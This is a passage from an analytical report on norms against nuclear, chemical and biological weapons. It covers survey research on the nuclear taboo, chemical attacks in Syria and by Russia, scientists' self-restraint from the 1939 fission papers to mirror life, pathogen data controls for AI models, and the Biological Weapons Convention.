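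Tannenwald asks why no government has used a nuclear weapon since 1945. The standard answer is deterrence, but the United States did not use the bomb in the costly Korean War, even though it had a near monopoly for about ten years that included the war. According to Price and Tannenwald, President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wanted to treat small nuclear weapons like any others. When they discussed how to end the war in spring 1953, public hostility to nuclear use worried them more than any material obstacle. During a 1958 crisis over Quemoy and Matsu, islands that Taiwan held off the Chinese coast, officials showed Dulles estimates of how many civilians a nuclear strike would kill, and there is some evidence that this made him less enthusiastic. By the 1991 Gulf War, a senior American official reportedly dismissed the nuclear option with the words "We just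 don't do things like that."

The objection to Tannenwald is that leaders had other reasons for restraint in most of these crises. In the early years they had few bombs, doubted that the bombs would be effective against some targets, and worried about their allies. The United States also never faced a threat to its survival that a nuclear strike might have removed, so nobody knows whether the taboo would have held in that case. Price and Tannenwald accept much of this, but reply that leaders in the 1950s considered nuclear strikes over quite minor interests, that later leaders would not have done so, and that deterrence theory cannot explain the change. They also concede that chance played a large role. Truman put the bomb under civilian control and dreaded using it again, and the history might have gone differently if Eisenhower had been president first.

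Eisenhower and Dulles thought the stigma against nuclear weapons was mistaken and tried to remove it, but it still influenced them during the Korean War because they had to reckon with voters and allies who felt it.

A taboo on one weapon may also make others easier to accept. In 1991 the coalition against Iraq used fuel-air explosives, and officials compared their blast to a small nuclear weapon's. The coalition also destroyed Iraq's power and water systems, and many civilians died from the disease and shortages that followed. Price and Tannenwald count both as "permissive effects" of the nuclear taboo.

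### How deep the public taboo goes

*Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) tested how strongly Americans object to using nuclear weapons, a revulsion that may have restrained Eisenhower. The researchers asked people to choose between a conventional and a nuclear strike on an al-Qaeda nuclear weapons laboratory. They gave different information to each of five groups of about 150 people, recruited by the polling firm YouGov, according to Pacific Standard's *How We Learned to Set Aside Our Moral Qualms*. When both strikes were equally likely to succeed, about a fifth of respondents preferred the nuclear one. When the conventional strike was half as likely to succeed, about half did. Opponents of the nuclear strike seemed mainly to fear setting a precedent that other countries might follow against the United States. The researchers had expected to need a strong military reason to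 overcome people's reluctance, but Press said they found "you barely have to put a finger on the scale."

The best-known follow-up, Sagan and Valentino's *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), recreated the choice the United States faced in 1945. In July 2015, a representative sample of Americans read a news story in which Iran attacked an American warship and Congress declared war. The president could march on Tehran and lose 20,000 American soldiers, or bomb the city of Mashhad to shock Iran into surrender. Sixty percent said they would approve of a nuclear strike that killed two million Iranian civilians, according to Stanford News' *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president’s use of nuclear weapons* (2017). Truthout's *Survey Reveals Public Support for Nuclear Strikes* gives the sample size as 620, citing the researchers' own newspaper summary.

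Approval is a looser test than preference, since people may back a president's decision that they would not have made themselves. The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives* reports that 67 percent of respondents preferred a conventional bombing that killed 100,000 civilians to the invasion, and 55.6 percent preferred a nuclear strike with the same death toll. So only a third were unwilling to choose the deliberate killing of 100,000 civilians, and making the strike nuclear put off about another 11 percent of respondents.

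Americans asked directly about Hiroshima express much less support for the bombing than they once did. In 1945, 53.5 percent supported dropping both bombs and another 22.7 percent wished that Truman had quickly used many more, War on the Rocks reports. By 2015, those shares had fallen to 28.5 and 2.9 percent. Sagan and Valentino argue that people can easily condemn a past decision when their answer has no consequences.

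NSC 68, a secret U.S. policy paper from 1950 quoted in Schwartz (2024), predicted that Americans would probably rally behind a nuclear war and that doubts would be more common abroad, particularly in Western Europe. Later survey experiments in the United States and India, described in Lawfare, found no gap between support for nuclear use by respondents' own country and by other countries. Between 37 and 54 percent supported nuclear use even when a foreign government carried it out, though none of the imagined targets had nuclear weapons.

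The newest experiment, Allison, Herzog and Sukin's *Too brutal for war* (2026), found much more aversion. The researchers surveyed 1,046 American adults in January 2023. Each respondent saw ten pairs of possible strikes on a Chinese or Russian munitions factory during a conflict with Japan, rated every strike from 1 (strong disapproval) to 5 (strong approval), and chose one from each pair. The researchers randomly varied the weapon, the expected deaths and the chance of success to estimate how much each changed approval with the others held constant.

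| Change to the strike | Effect on approval |
|---|---|
| Cyber instead of conventional weapon | +0.06 (not statistically significant) |
| Cluster munitions instead of conventional | −0.24 |
| Chemical instead of conventional | −0.73 |
| Biological instead of conventional | −0.76 |
| Nuclear instead of conventional | −0.91 |
| "Many" deaths instead of "some" | −0.33 |
| "A massive amount" of deaths instead of "some" | −0.57 |
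| 95 percent chance of success instead of 65 | +0.18 |

Allison and colleagues rank casualties as the strongest influence overall, and 71.4 percent of respondents called them very important. But in these estimates, using a nuclear or chemical weapon reduced approval more than raising deaths from "some" to "a massive amount" did. Asked to choose between a nuclear strike with a 95 percent chance of success and a non-nuclear one with a 65 percent chance, 76 percent of respondents chose the non-nuclear strike. Respondents thought a chemical attack (87.6 percent) hardly more likely to provoke a serious counterattack than a conventional one (87.1 percent), so fear of retaliation does not explain the pattern.

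These findings contradict the earlier ones less than they seem to. Allison and colleagues offered several alternatives to the nuclear strike, described adversaries that could retaliate with nuclear weapons, and put no American soldiers' lives at stake. They also recruited through an online panel that they do not claim fully represents the country. Across the experiments, respondents strongly disliked these weapons but often dropped their objection to save their own country's soldiers. This is a fairly strong norm but not a taboo in the strict sense, which would hold even when breaking it offered a large advantage. Allison and colleagues also cite research in which many people who said they opposed chemical weapons on principle turned out not to mean it.

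### Syria, the assassinations and Ukraine

The chemical weapons taboo has been tested harder than the nuclear one in recent years, because governments have used chemical weapons. On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, in the suburbs of Damascus. Estimates of the dead run from several hundred to more than 1,400. Price (2013) observes in *The World's Red Line* that the attack provoked a response from the United States and others that more than 100,000 earlier casualties in the Syrian war had not. Under threat of American air strikes, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention within weeks and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and other countries destroyed what it gave up. In *Taboo or Not Taboo* (October 2013), Price argued that the attack was strengthening the taboo. Both sides in the war denied responsibility, which implied that no government wanting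 to be accepted as legitimate could admit to such an attack.

Events in the following years weakened this argument. By January 2026, investigators from the OPCW, which oversees the Convention, had attributed six cases to the Syrian air force and one to the jihadist group Islamic State, according to Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy*. According to The Brussels Times' *OPCW implicates Syrian air force as EU condemns chemical weapon attacks* (2026), their latest report found reasonable grounds to believe that an air force helicopter dropped a chlorine cylinder on the town of Kafr Zeita in October 2016, injuring 35 identified people and affecting dozens more. The finding came more than nine years after the attack. In the meantime, OPCW member states suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021, and the United States fired missiles at Syrian military sites in 2017 and, with Britain and France,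 in 2018.

Punishment of individuals became possible only after rebels overthrew President Assad in December 2024. In May 2026 searchers found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. The Syrian state news agency SANA reported in *بعثة سوريا لدى منظمة الحظر* that 25 of the munitions were similar to those used at Ghouta and that the new authorities had detained 18 people connected with the programme, including senior officers and former scientists. In August the OPCW confirmed the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction in Syria since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026). Nineteen of the OPCW's 26 questions about Syria's original declaration were still open.

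Other governments have used nerve agents against individuals. In February 2017 two women smeared VX on the face of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at Kuala Lumpur airport, and he died within the hour. The United States blamed North Korea, which has never joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. Russia is a party to the convention and announced in September 2017 that it had destroyed its whole stockpile. Six months later somebody poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter Yulia in the English city of Salisbury. The OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the poison, one of the Novichok nerve agents first developed in the Soviet Union. A local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died that summer after handling a discarded bottle of it. In 2020 the OPCW found a poison of the same type in samples from the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny. The OPCW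 did not name a culprit in either case, and Russia denied involvement in both.

The main chemical used in Ukraine has been tear gas. Police in many countries may use it on rioters, but the Convention forbids it as a method of warfare. In November 2024, and again in 2025, the OPCW reported finding the tear gas CS in samples from the Ukrainian front, without saying who had used it. The United States accused Russia in 2024 of also using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, and in 2025 the Dutch and German intelligence services said that Russian use of chemicals had become routine. Russia denies this and accuses Ukraine of the same. Allison and colleagues suspect that the public judges tear gas much less harshly than nerve agent. If they are right, an army can break the rule with tear gas and provoke little public outrage.

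### Whether denial keeps a norm alive

Price says in BackStory's *Rules of Engagement*, a radio programme on American history, that governments' refusal to admit using gas helped to mark such weapons as aberrant. Finnemore and Sikkink similarly look for evidence of a norm in the excuses people make. By that measure, the chemical taboo remains strong. Nobody now publicly calls gas humane, as Senator Reed did, and Syria, Russia and North Korea have all denied using chemical weapons rather than defending their use.

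But denial is easy, and it protects the offender. A government that is never caught, or is caught nine years later, can benefit from the weapon and keep most of its reputation. Denial therefore shows that the government expects others to disapprove, but not that their disapproval prevented anything. In Syria, it did not prevent the later chlorine attacks.

Open justification, imitation by other armies, and weaker reactions each time would be better signs that the norm against chemical weapons is declining. Governments have rarely justified chemical attacks openly. Imitation is harder to rule out, given Russia's record since 2018. Reactions have varied widely, from missile strikes on Syria and the expulsion of more than 100 Russian diplomats after the Salisbury poisoning to the muted response to tear gas in Ukraine. The norm probably still controls what governments admit, but it now has less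 influence on what they do, especially when the dose is small or the evidence is hard to collect.

### What carries over to private attackers

Much of this restraint depended on the position of the people making the decision. Eisenhower answered to voters and allies. Hitler risked retaliation against German cities. Assad wanted other governments to see his as legitimate, and joining the Convention in 2013 helped him avoid air strikes. Even a dictator needs officers, pilots and chemists to carry out the order, and an army that has never trained with gas will not improvise its use in war. A private attacker has no electorate or territory and may have no subordinates. An attacker who wants notoriety would welcome the disgust that embarrasses a government.

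A government that uses poison gas lies about it because it expects to go on dealing with other governments afterwards. Lone attackers have no such relations to protect, so they don't have this reason to deny an attack.

Sagan and Valentino found that a large majority of those who favoured the nuclear strike held the Iranian people partly responsible, because they had not overthrown their government. These ordinary respondents set aside the rule against killing civilians once they had found a reason to blame the victims. Private offenders who plan mass killings may reason similarly about a nation, a religion or humanity as a whole. A stronger norm against a particular weapon would not change that reasoning, but a relative or friend who heard it might recognise it as a warning sign.

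The most transferable lesson of this history concerns preparation. Gas remained a marginal weapon in the Second World War partly because military professionals had declined to make it a standard one long before anyone had to decide whether to use it. Laboratory directors, journal editors and company executives can likewise decide which dangerous work becomes routine in their field before an attacker asks for it.

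## Scientists restraining their own research, from 1939 to mirror life

Physicists had to decide whether to restrain their own research in 1939, when only a few laboratories could test whether an atomic bomb was possible. Biologists have since tried several times to hold back dangerous research or its publication. The attempts that lasted had the backing of someone who controlled funding, journals or licences.

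### Fission papers, 1939 to 1940

In January 1939 physicists learned that uranium atoms could split. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee at Columbia University in New York, realised that if each split released extra neutrons, these could split more atoms, and a chain reaction and perhaps a bomb might follow. On 2 February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose Paris laboratory was looking for those neutrons, and raised the idea of keeping such results out of print so that Germany would not learn of them. Szilard had no authority over other physicists, but his Columbia colleague Enrico Fermi went along with the idea despite disliking secrecy, and the group sent its papers to the *Physical Review* and asked the journal to delay publishing them.

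Joliot-Curie's team published in *Nature* in March. In early April Joliot-Curie turned down a second appeal to withhold results, partly because American reports had already made the subject public, and the Columbia group released its own papers. He had never agreed to the plan, but his refusal alone was enough to end it. Later that month, German physicists wrote to their government about the possible use of uranium for power and explosives.

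The second attempt went better. In June 1940 two Berkeley physicists published their discovery of a new element made from uranium, and British scientists protested that the publication could help Germany. Gregory Breit, a University of Wisconsin physicist, had already been pressing the National Research Council, which advised the American government, to review such papers. Journal editors agreed to send articles on fission to a committee, which asked authors to delay publication. Journals could record when they received a paper and print it after the war, so authors did not lose credit. Louis Turner of Princeton, who had seen a way to get bomb material from the common form of uranium, waited until 1946 to publish.

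Breit's scheme had no more legal force than Szilard's. But only a handful of editors in one country had to agree to it, and by that summer Germany had conquered France. Its organisers did not foresee that the lack of published papers could itself alert other countries. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped printing anything on fission, guessed that the work had become secret, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project.

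### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1975

By 1973 biologists could join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria, and some worried that a modified bacterium might spread disease outside the laboratory. The US National Academy of Sciences asked for advice from Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist who had postponed his own experiment after colleagues objected. In July 1974 Berg and ten others, including several of the scientists best able to do this research, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment until they understood the hazards better.

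Following the letter was voluntary, but the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most such research in the United States, supported the pause, and nobody is known to have broken it. In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to end the pause, match the level of containment to the estimated risk, and not do the most dangerous experiments. The next year the NIH turned this agreement into guidelines that its grant holders had to follow, though companies could ignore them.

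The best-known defection came in 1980, when Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, used altered genes to try to treat two patients abroad before his university's review board had approved the experiment. He lost research grants and gave up a senior post.

People still cite Asilomar as the model for scientific self-government, but it was about accidents, and the organisers left deliberate misuse off the agenda. Soviet scientists attended while their government was starting a secret programme to turn the same techniques into weapons.

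### Bird flu, 2011 to 2026

Deliberate misuse was the main worry in 2011. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for people. The teams wanted to know whether the virus could cause a human pandemic, and the NIH had helped pay for both projects. In December a US advisory board on biosecurity, whose advice was not binding, recommended that *Science* and *Nature* print the conclusions but leave out the methods.

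The researchers agreed to pause their work but not to censor their papers. In January 2012, 39 flu scientists, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in this kind of work, which they later extended to a year. The plan to remove details from the papers collapsed, largely because no government had a system for sharing those details with scientists who had a good reason to see them. A World Health Organization (WHO) meeting favoured full publication. In March the advisory board read revised manuscripts and reversed its position, backing publication of Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. The Dutch government made Fouchier apply for an export licence before sending his paper abroad. He applied under protest and got it, and both papers were out by June.

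Stronger restraint came through funding. The US government stopped paying for some of these experiments from 2014 to 2017 and then allowed them case by case. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal agencies from funding work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways, if serious harm to society could result. Scientists who fail to recognise and report such a result can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. In the commentary *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026), the virologist Wain-Hobson counts experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's among those now forbidden. The 2026 policy replaces frameworks from 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024, according to *HHS to stop funding ‘dangerous’ life sciences research* (Becker's Hospital Review).

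The ban has two large gaps. According to a footnote, the government could not stop privately funded work until Congress or regulators acted. Purely computational research, including the use of AI to design new biological agents, is also mostly still allowed. Some people who share the ban's aim oppose it, including infectious disease experts quoted in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), who warn that restricting carefully regulated research could leave the country less prepared for an outbreak.

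### He Jiankui, 2018

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist at a university in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited when they were embryos, to try to make them resistant to HIV. Three years earlier, an international summit organised by the American, British and Chinese science academies had declared it irresponsible to do this before scientists had settled the safety questions and society had broadly agreed. Chinese guidelines from 2003 also forbade it but set no penalty, and he went ahead with a forged ethics approval.

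More than a hundred Chinese scientists condemned He Jiankui's work almost at once. His university dismissed him in January 2019. That December a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally, fined him 3 million yuan and convicted two collaborators. In 2021 China amended its criminal law to cover implanting edited embryos, so in this case a scandal within the profession led to a legal prohibition.

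But these penalties all came after the twins were born. He cared about his standing among scientists, which should have made him easy to restrain, but he seems to have expected that success would win them over. Several foreign scientists had known of his plans. One Nobel laureate learned of the pregnancy months before the announcement and told He by email that he disapproved, but raised no public alarm. Disapproval was common among those who knew, but they had no obvious authority to report to and no clear duty to report.

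### Codes of conduct

Codes of conduct are meant to influence scientists at an earlier stage. In 2015 the OPCW brought together chemists from more than twenty countries, who wrote the Hague Ethical Guidelines. Under the guidelines, chemists should use their science to benefit people and the environment, watch for misuse and teach others about it. The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines of 2021 contain ten similar principles for biologists. Tianjin University wrote them with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and an international association of science academies. Both texts are models for universities and professional societies to adapt. Neither creates a penalty or a body to hear complaints, and the 2022 review conference of the Biological Weapons Convention ended without endorsing the Tianjin text.

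There is little evidence on whether working scientists know these codes, let alone follow them. From 2004 the researchers Brian Rappert and Malcolm Dando ran seminars with more than 2,000 life scientists in over a dozen countries, and met few who had thought much about how weapons makers might use their work. In a more encouraging survey, published in 2009 by the US National Research Council and the American Association for the Advancement of Science, about 15 percent of respondents had changed something in their own work out of concern about misuse, for example by dropping a project or leaving details out of an article. But only about a fifth of the scientists approached replied, and those already worried about misuse were probably more likely to reply. Both studies are older than the codes, so they cannot show whether the codes work.

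A code could still matter if an employer trains its staff in it and can dismiss people who break it. Worried colleagues can also cite it, which might have helped the people who knew about He's plans.

### Mirror life: a norm before the capability

The Tianjin guidelines helped inspire the most ambitious attempt at restraint so far, which concerns mirror life. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand, and all known life builds its DNA and proteins from one form of each. A mirror organism would be made entirely from the opposite forms. WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* describes mirror life as hypothetical, with no reproducing mirror organism reported.

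In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) that nobody should make mirror bacteria, which would be built from mirror-image molecules. Immune systems recognise germs largely by molecular shape, so mirror bacteria might evade the defences of people, animals and plants. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not infect or eat them. The scientists could not rule out lethal infections across a large share of species. They called for a ban on research that aims to create mirror bacteria and asked funders to announce that they would not support it. They also wanted governments to consider monitoring purchases of certain mirror-image ingredients and passing new laws.

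The warning is convincing largely because of who signed it. Some signatories had made mirror bacteria a long-term goal, and most had at first doubted that the danger was serious. Adamala and Glass, in *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, recall that they had started work on a mirror cell around 2018. They describe themselves as defenders of free research who seldom call for bans. Their call for restraint is more persuasive because they gave up their own project.

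Not everyone accepts the biology behind the warning about mirror life. According to the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025), the researcher Perrin thought the warning included too little about how immune systems might respond and which drugs could help. Some of the claims also can't be tested safely, because finding out whether a mirror bacterium would spread in the wild would require a real one.

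The campaign has since continued through a long series of meetings. At a February 2025 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of Asilomar, participants signed an appeal against creating mirror life unless research convincingly showed it to be safe, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. The Institut Pasteur in Paris hosted the first international conference on mirror life that June. Meetings in Manchester and at the US National Academies followed in September, and *Mirror Life* (2025) notes that two articles in *Nature* the same week discussed how far restrictions should go. *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (Gillum, Daemmrich and Vogel, 2025) describes a workshop near the US Capitol that included biosafety officers and congressional staff.

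Official bodies have started to respond, some more strongly than others. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium as a precaution. *Mirror Life*, a March 2026 brief from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, calls for a global forum to set "red lines" well before anyone could build a mirror organism. Britain's main research funder has only added the subject to its guidance on research open to misuse. The American policy of July 2026 goes furthest, barring federal agencies from funding the creation of mirror organisms.

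By autumn 2026, the norm had wide support among scientists, and one large funder would act on it, but there was no binding international ban. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, by co-hosts of a September meeting in Singapore, points out that many of the restrictions so far work through funding and don't cover privately funded research. The article also reports no agreement on where the red line should be, because the steps towards a mirror bacterium also produce useful medicines. One dialysis drug already consists almost wholly of mirror-image building blocks. The article proposes closer scrutiny as a project approaches a self-replicating organism, which is sensible but requires somebody to judge how close each project is.

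It is uncertain how long the campaign has. Adamala and colleagues estimated in 2024 that mirror life was at least a decade away, and the UN board still described that as the common view in 2026. The Singapore paper suggests the time may be shorter. A Minnesota team has since assembled a simple synthetic cell that grew and divided for a few generations, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that a sufficiently powerful AI model could speed up the work considerably.

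Governments have rarely restricted a technology this early. *Controlling Tomorrow* (2019) observes that arms control mostly deals with technologies at least one side already has, because states hide their research to stop it spreading and so cannot tell how far rivals have got until it is too late to agree on limits. Mirror life is in some ways easier to restrict than past cases. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that nuclear weapons already existed and gave their owners a strategic advantage when experts sounded the alarm, whereas mirror bacteria do not exist and seem to offer little that scientists cannot get in other ways.

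Even so, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) think somebody may try to create mirror life, according to their RAND study, *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*. Some scientists may not believe the warnings, some may trust their own containment, and some governments or groups may imagine that they could control mirror life as a weapon. Evidence and peer pressure can work on the scientists. For the governments and groups, Kalra and colleagues recommend openness, above all with China, and a clear American promise never to develop mirror life even if others seem to be doing so. Some of the signatories also wrote in Think Global Health that scientific self-restraint is not enough and that governments must turn the concern into lasting policy.

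No private attacker could make mirror life today. The norm protects against private attackers indirectly, by discouraging well-equipped laboratories from developing a method that others could copy. A first success by a respectable team would therefore be almost as worrying as one by a hostile team.

### Pathogen data and artificial intelligence

The same anniversary conference in 2025 produced a second appeal, in which more than 100 researchers endorsed controls on biological data to stop people using AI for purposes such as weapons development. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) turned the idea into a scheme that sorts data into five levels, from 0 to 4, by how much it could help an AI model learn dangerous things about viruses. The vast majority of biological data falls in level 0 and stays open to everyone. Level 4 covers data on changes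 that make a virus more contagious or more harmful, if the virus belongs to a family likely to cause pandemics in people.

Restrictions increase with each level. For the most sensitive data, Bloomfield and colleagues favour secure computing environments, where approved scientists run their programs where the data is held and only checked results leave. English and American health researchers already work this way with patient records. A system like this might have saved the compromise over the bird flu papers, which failed because nobody could share the methods selectively.

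There is some evidence that leaving data out of training limits what a model can do. Bloomfield and colleagues note that the protein model ESM3 did noticeably worse on virus-related tests after its developers excluded viral proteins from its training. But they describe their levels as hypotheses and admit that some models make useful predictions about viruses from plain genetic sequences, which the scheme places in a low level. If future models can learn enough from such data, the levels would need revision.

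Some developers already leave risky data out of their models' training. Scientific American describes a team that designed new viruses that infect only bacteria, using an AI model trained without data on viruses of plants and animals. The magazine calls such precautions largely voluntary. In Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), Jassi Pannu, who co-wrote the data proposal, says that developers have no expert guidance on which data is risky and must make their best guess. Leaving data out also achieves less while it remains on the internet, since less scrupulous people can use it to train a released model further.

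The main objection is that data access controls could slow the response to an outbreak, when speed matters most. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) considers this objection to a scheme its author otherwise admires. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions on data about any pathogen that is causing a serious outbreak. That answers part of the worry, but somebody would have to decide quickly, and scientists might need data on a related virus before the outbreak began. The scheme mainly covers new data and would not recall what has already been published, so its value depends on how much of the most dangerous data has yet to be produced.

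### Asilomar again, April 2026

On 8 and 9 April 2026 the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, a research centre in California, held a conference at Asilomar on AI and nuclear and biological weapons. More than 100 people came from AI companies, universities, foreign ministries and US national laboratories, according to the centre's *CNS Organizes Iconic Asilomar Conference on AI and WMD* (2026). The conference secretariat published seven principles in June. *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) asks AI developers to assess dangerous capabilities before releasing a model and to support stronger oversight as risks grow. Other principles would keep decisions to use nuclear weapons under human control and open rule-making to countries around the world.

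The new meeting compares unfavourably with the 1975 meeting its name recalls. In 1975 the participants included many of the people who did the risky work, they voted on specific experiments, and the NIH was ready to make the result a condition of funding. In 2026 the five members of the secretariat adopted the principles based on the discussions, and the principles set no thresholds for when a company should hold back a model. No funder requires companies to follow them, since AI companies raise their money from investors and customers.

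The organisers, Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), acknowledge in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that many firms and investors do not yet see restraint over nuclear and biological risks as their responsibility. They add that several leading AI companies and some governments have endorsed continuing the process, and they plan a second conference for April 2027. In *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*, Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026) call for a permanent forum where developers and weapons experts would decide together which capabilities need limits, replacing each company's ad hoc decisions. Such a forum would be useful, but it could only advise, and a company could decline its advice, as Joliot-Curie did, if following it seemed too expensive.

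### When restraint holds

Only a few groups could do the relevant experiments in 1940, 1974 and 2012, and their members knew each other. They published in the same journals and often depended on the same funder, so an editor or grant officer could stop work without the police. The campaigners against mirror life come from a similarly small circle. At least five of them, including Weiwen Zhang of Tianjin University, also signed NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks*, which calls for guardrails for the use of AI in biology. Having both Chinese and American signatories matters a good deal because either country could undo the other's restraint in this field.

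Restraint has also lasted better when scientists had to give up little. Physicists who withheld papers under Breit's arrangement kept their claim to a discovery, and the flu researchers gave up a year of work. He Jiankui expected fame from being first and saw breaking the norm as the best move of his career.

AI weakens the first of these conditions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) summarises a Washington roundtable where experts noted that many safety frameworks assume only a small set of well-resourced institutions can do dangerous biology, while widely available AI models may be enabling others to do it too. Someone outside those institutions has no grant to lose and may never submit a paper. Several participants still thought that setting norms through scientific meetings could help when formal diplomacy moves slowly, and it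 probably can among scientists. Such norms affect a lone attacker mainly by limiting what journals, databases and laboratories make available.

An insider, by contrast, does work within the profession. Yet Bruce Ivins, the US Army researcher whom the FBI blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters, had a long career in the kind of laboratory where these norms are strongest.

### Does self-regulation mainly protect the profession?

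Critics of Asilomar have long argued that scientists regulate themselves chiefly to keep lawmakers out. The history partly supports them. The biologists at Asilomar defined the problem as one of laboratory safety, their own area of expertise, and left out questions on which the public might have wanted a say. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of the work at Harvard and MIT for several months and then wrote its own rules. In 1977 Congress considered several bills to regulate the research nationally, but scientists lobbied hard against them and none passed. The flu researchers also paused their work when governments were threatening to step in, and they resumed it after a year with their papers published in full.

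Rules that protect a profession can also protect the public, though. The NIH guidelines were at first tighter than many biologists wanted, and the NIH relaxed them after years without the kind of accident people had feared. Without the scientists' letter, there might have been no rules in 1976, since few legislators understood the technique. The objection is stronger as a criticism of the scope of scientists' self-restraint than of their motives. Scientists are good at noticing hazards in experiments they can imagine doing, but poor at policing ambitious colleagues or questioning the direction of their field.

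The mirror life campaign fits the critics' account less well, because its leaders are asking for laws. But they have deliberately exempted the mirror-image drugs and synthetic cells that several of them work on. The exemption may be justified, since those projects have real benefits, but the people who gain from it should not decide it alone. A legislative proposal to license or inspect private laboratories would be a better test of their motives, because it would burden the signatories along with everyone else.

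## The biological weapons ban without inspections, 1969 to 2026

The RAND study's suggestion that the United States promise never to develop mirror life, even if other countries seem to be doing so, has a precedent. On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon gave up biological weapons and promised to destroy the American stockpile without waiting for any other government. The Biological Weapons Convention followed and now covers nearly every country, but it still has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union violated it on an enormous scale from the start.

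### Nixon's renunciation

The US Army set up its biological programme in 1941, fearing that Germany and Japan were developing such weapons, and by 1969 it employed about 3,000 people. The pressure to end it came largely from anger over chemical weapons, which critics treated as one subject with biological weapons. American forces in Vietnam were using tear gas and herbicides on a massive scale, and accidents during the testing and transport of poison weapons had alarmed people at home. Congress held hearings, and Nixon ordered a review, which recommended giving up biological weapons altogether.

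Nixon's advisers also had strategic reasons, according to McCauley and Payne's *The Illogic of the Biological Weapons Taboo* (2010). Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, thought the weapons too unpredictable for retaliation and so useful mainly for striking first. Officials also worried that a cheap weapon would let poorer countries threaten the United States, which had nuclear weapons and gained little from a cheaper alternative. Between May 1971 and May 1972 the Defense Department destroyed its stores at an arsenal in Arkansas, including tens of thousands of munitions. It kept a defensive research programme on half the old budget. Moral objections and military judgement both favoured the decision, and it is unclear whether either would have been enough alone.

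### The Convention and the Soviet programme

Governments signed the Convention in 1972, adding a ban on making and keeping biological weapons to the Geneva Protocol's ban on using them. The Convention's preamble calls their use "repugnant to the conscience of mankind". According to *The Biological Weapons Taboo* (Bentley, 2023), the American diplomat James Leonard said the aim was to get the taboo "on the books". Negotiators left out inspections because they thought effective checking was impossible. A government that suspects a breach can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation.

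The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that kept the treaty's official copies. It already had a biological weapons programme when it signed, and it then expanded the programme behind a nominally civilian organisation, Biopreparat, whose institutes also did real medical work. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the United States could not prove otherwise. President Boris Yeltsin of Russia admitted to the programme only in 1992.

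By then the Soviet programme had lasted more than six decades and employed tens of thousands of people, according to *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon* (Cross and Carus, 2025), which compares past state programmes. Very few of them told anyone. The first senior scientist to inform the West was Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of an institute in Leningrad, who defected to Britain in 1989. Fear and secrecy explain much of the silence, as does the belief that the Americans were cheating too. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, later wrote that he believed this until December 1991, when he visited American sites with a Soviet delegation and found no weapons work. The norm had not stopped him from making weapons while he thought the Americans had abandoned it, but soon after the visit he left the programme and emigrated to the United States.

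### The failure of the inspection protocol

In 1991 the Convention's members asked a group of experts how they might check compliance, and from 1995 a negotiating group drafted a protocol that would have added inspections. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001 and in December called for an end to the group. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued that almost any serious biological laboratory could switch to weapons work. The United States alone had tens of thousands of potentially relevant sites, so nobody could list them all. American officials also said the inspections would miss cheating, cost too much and expose the secrets of drug companies and the country's biodefence research.

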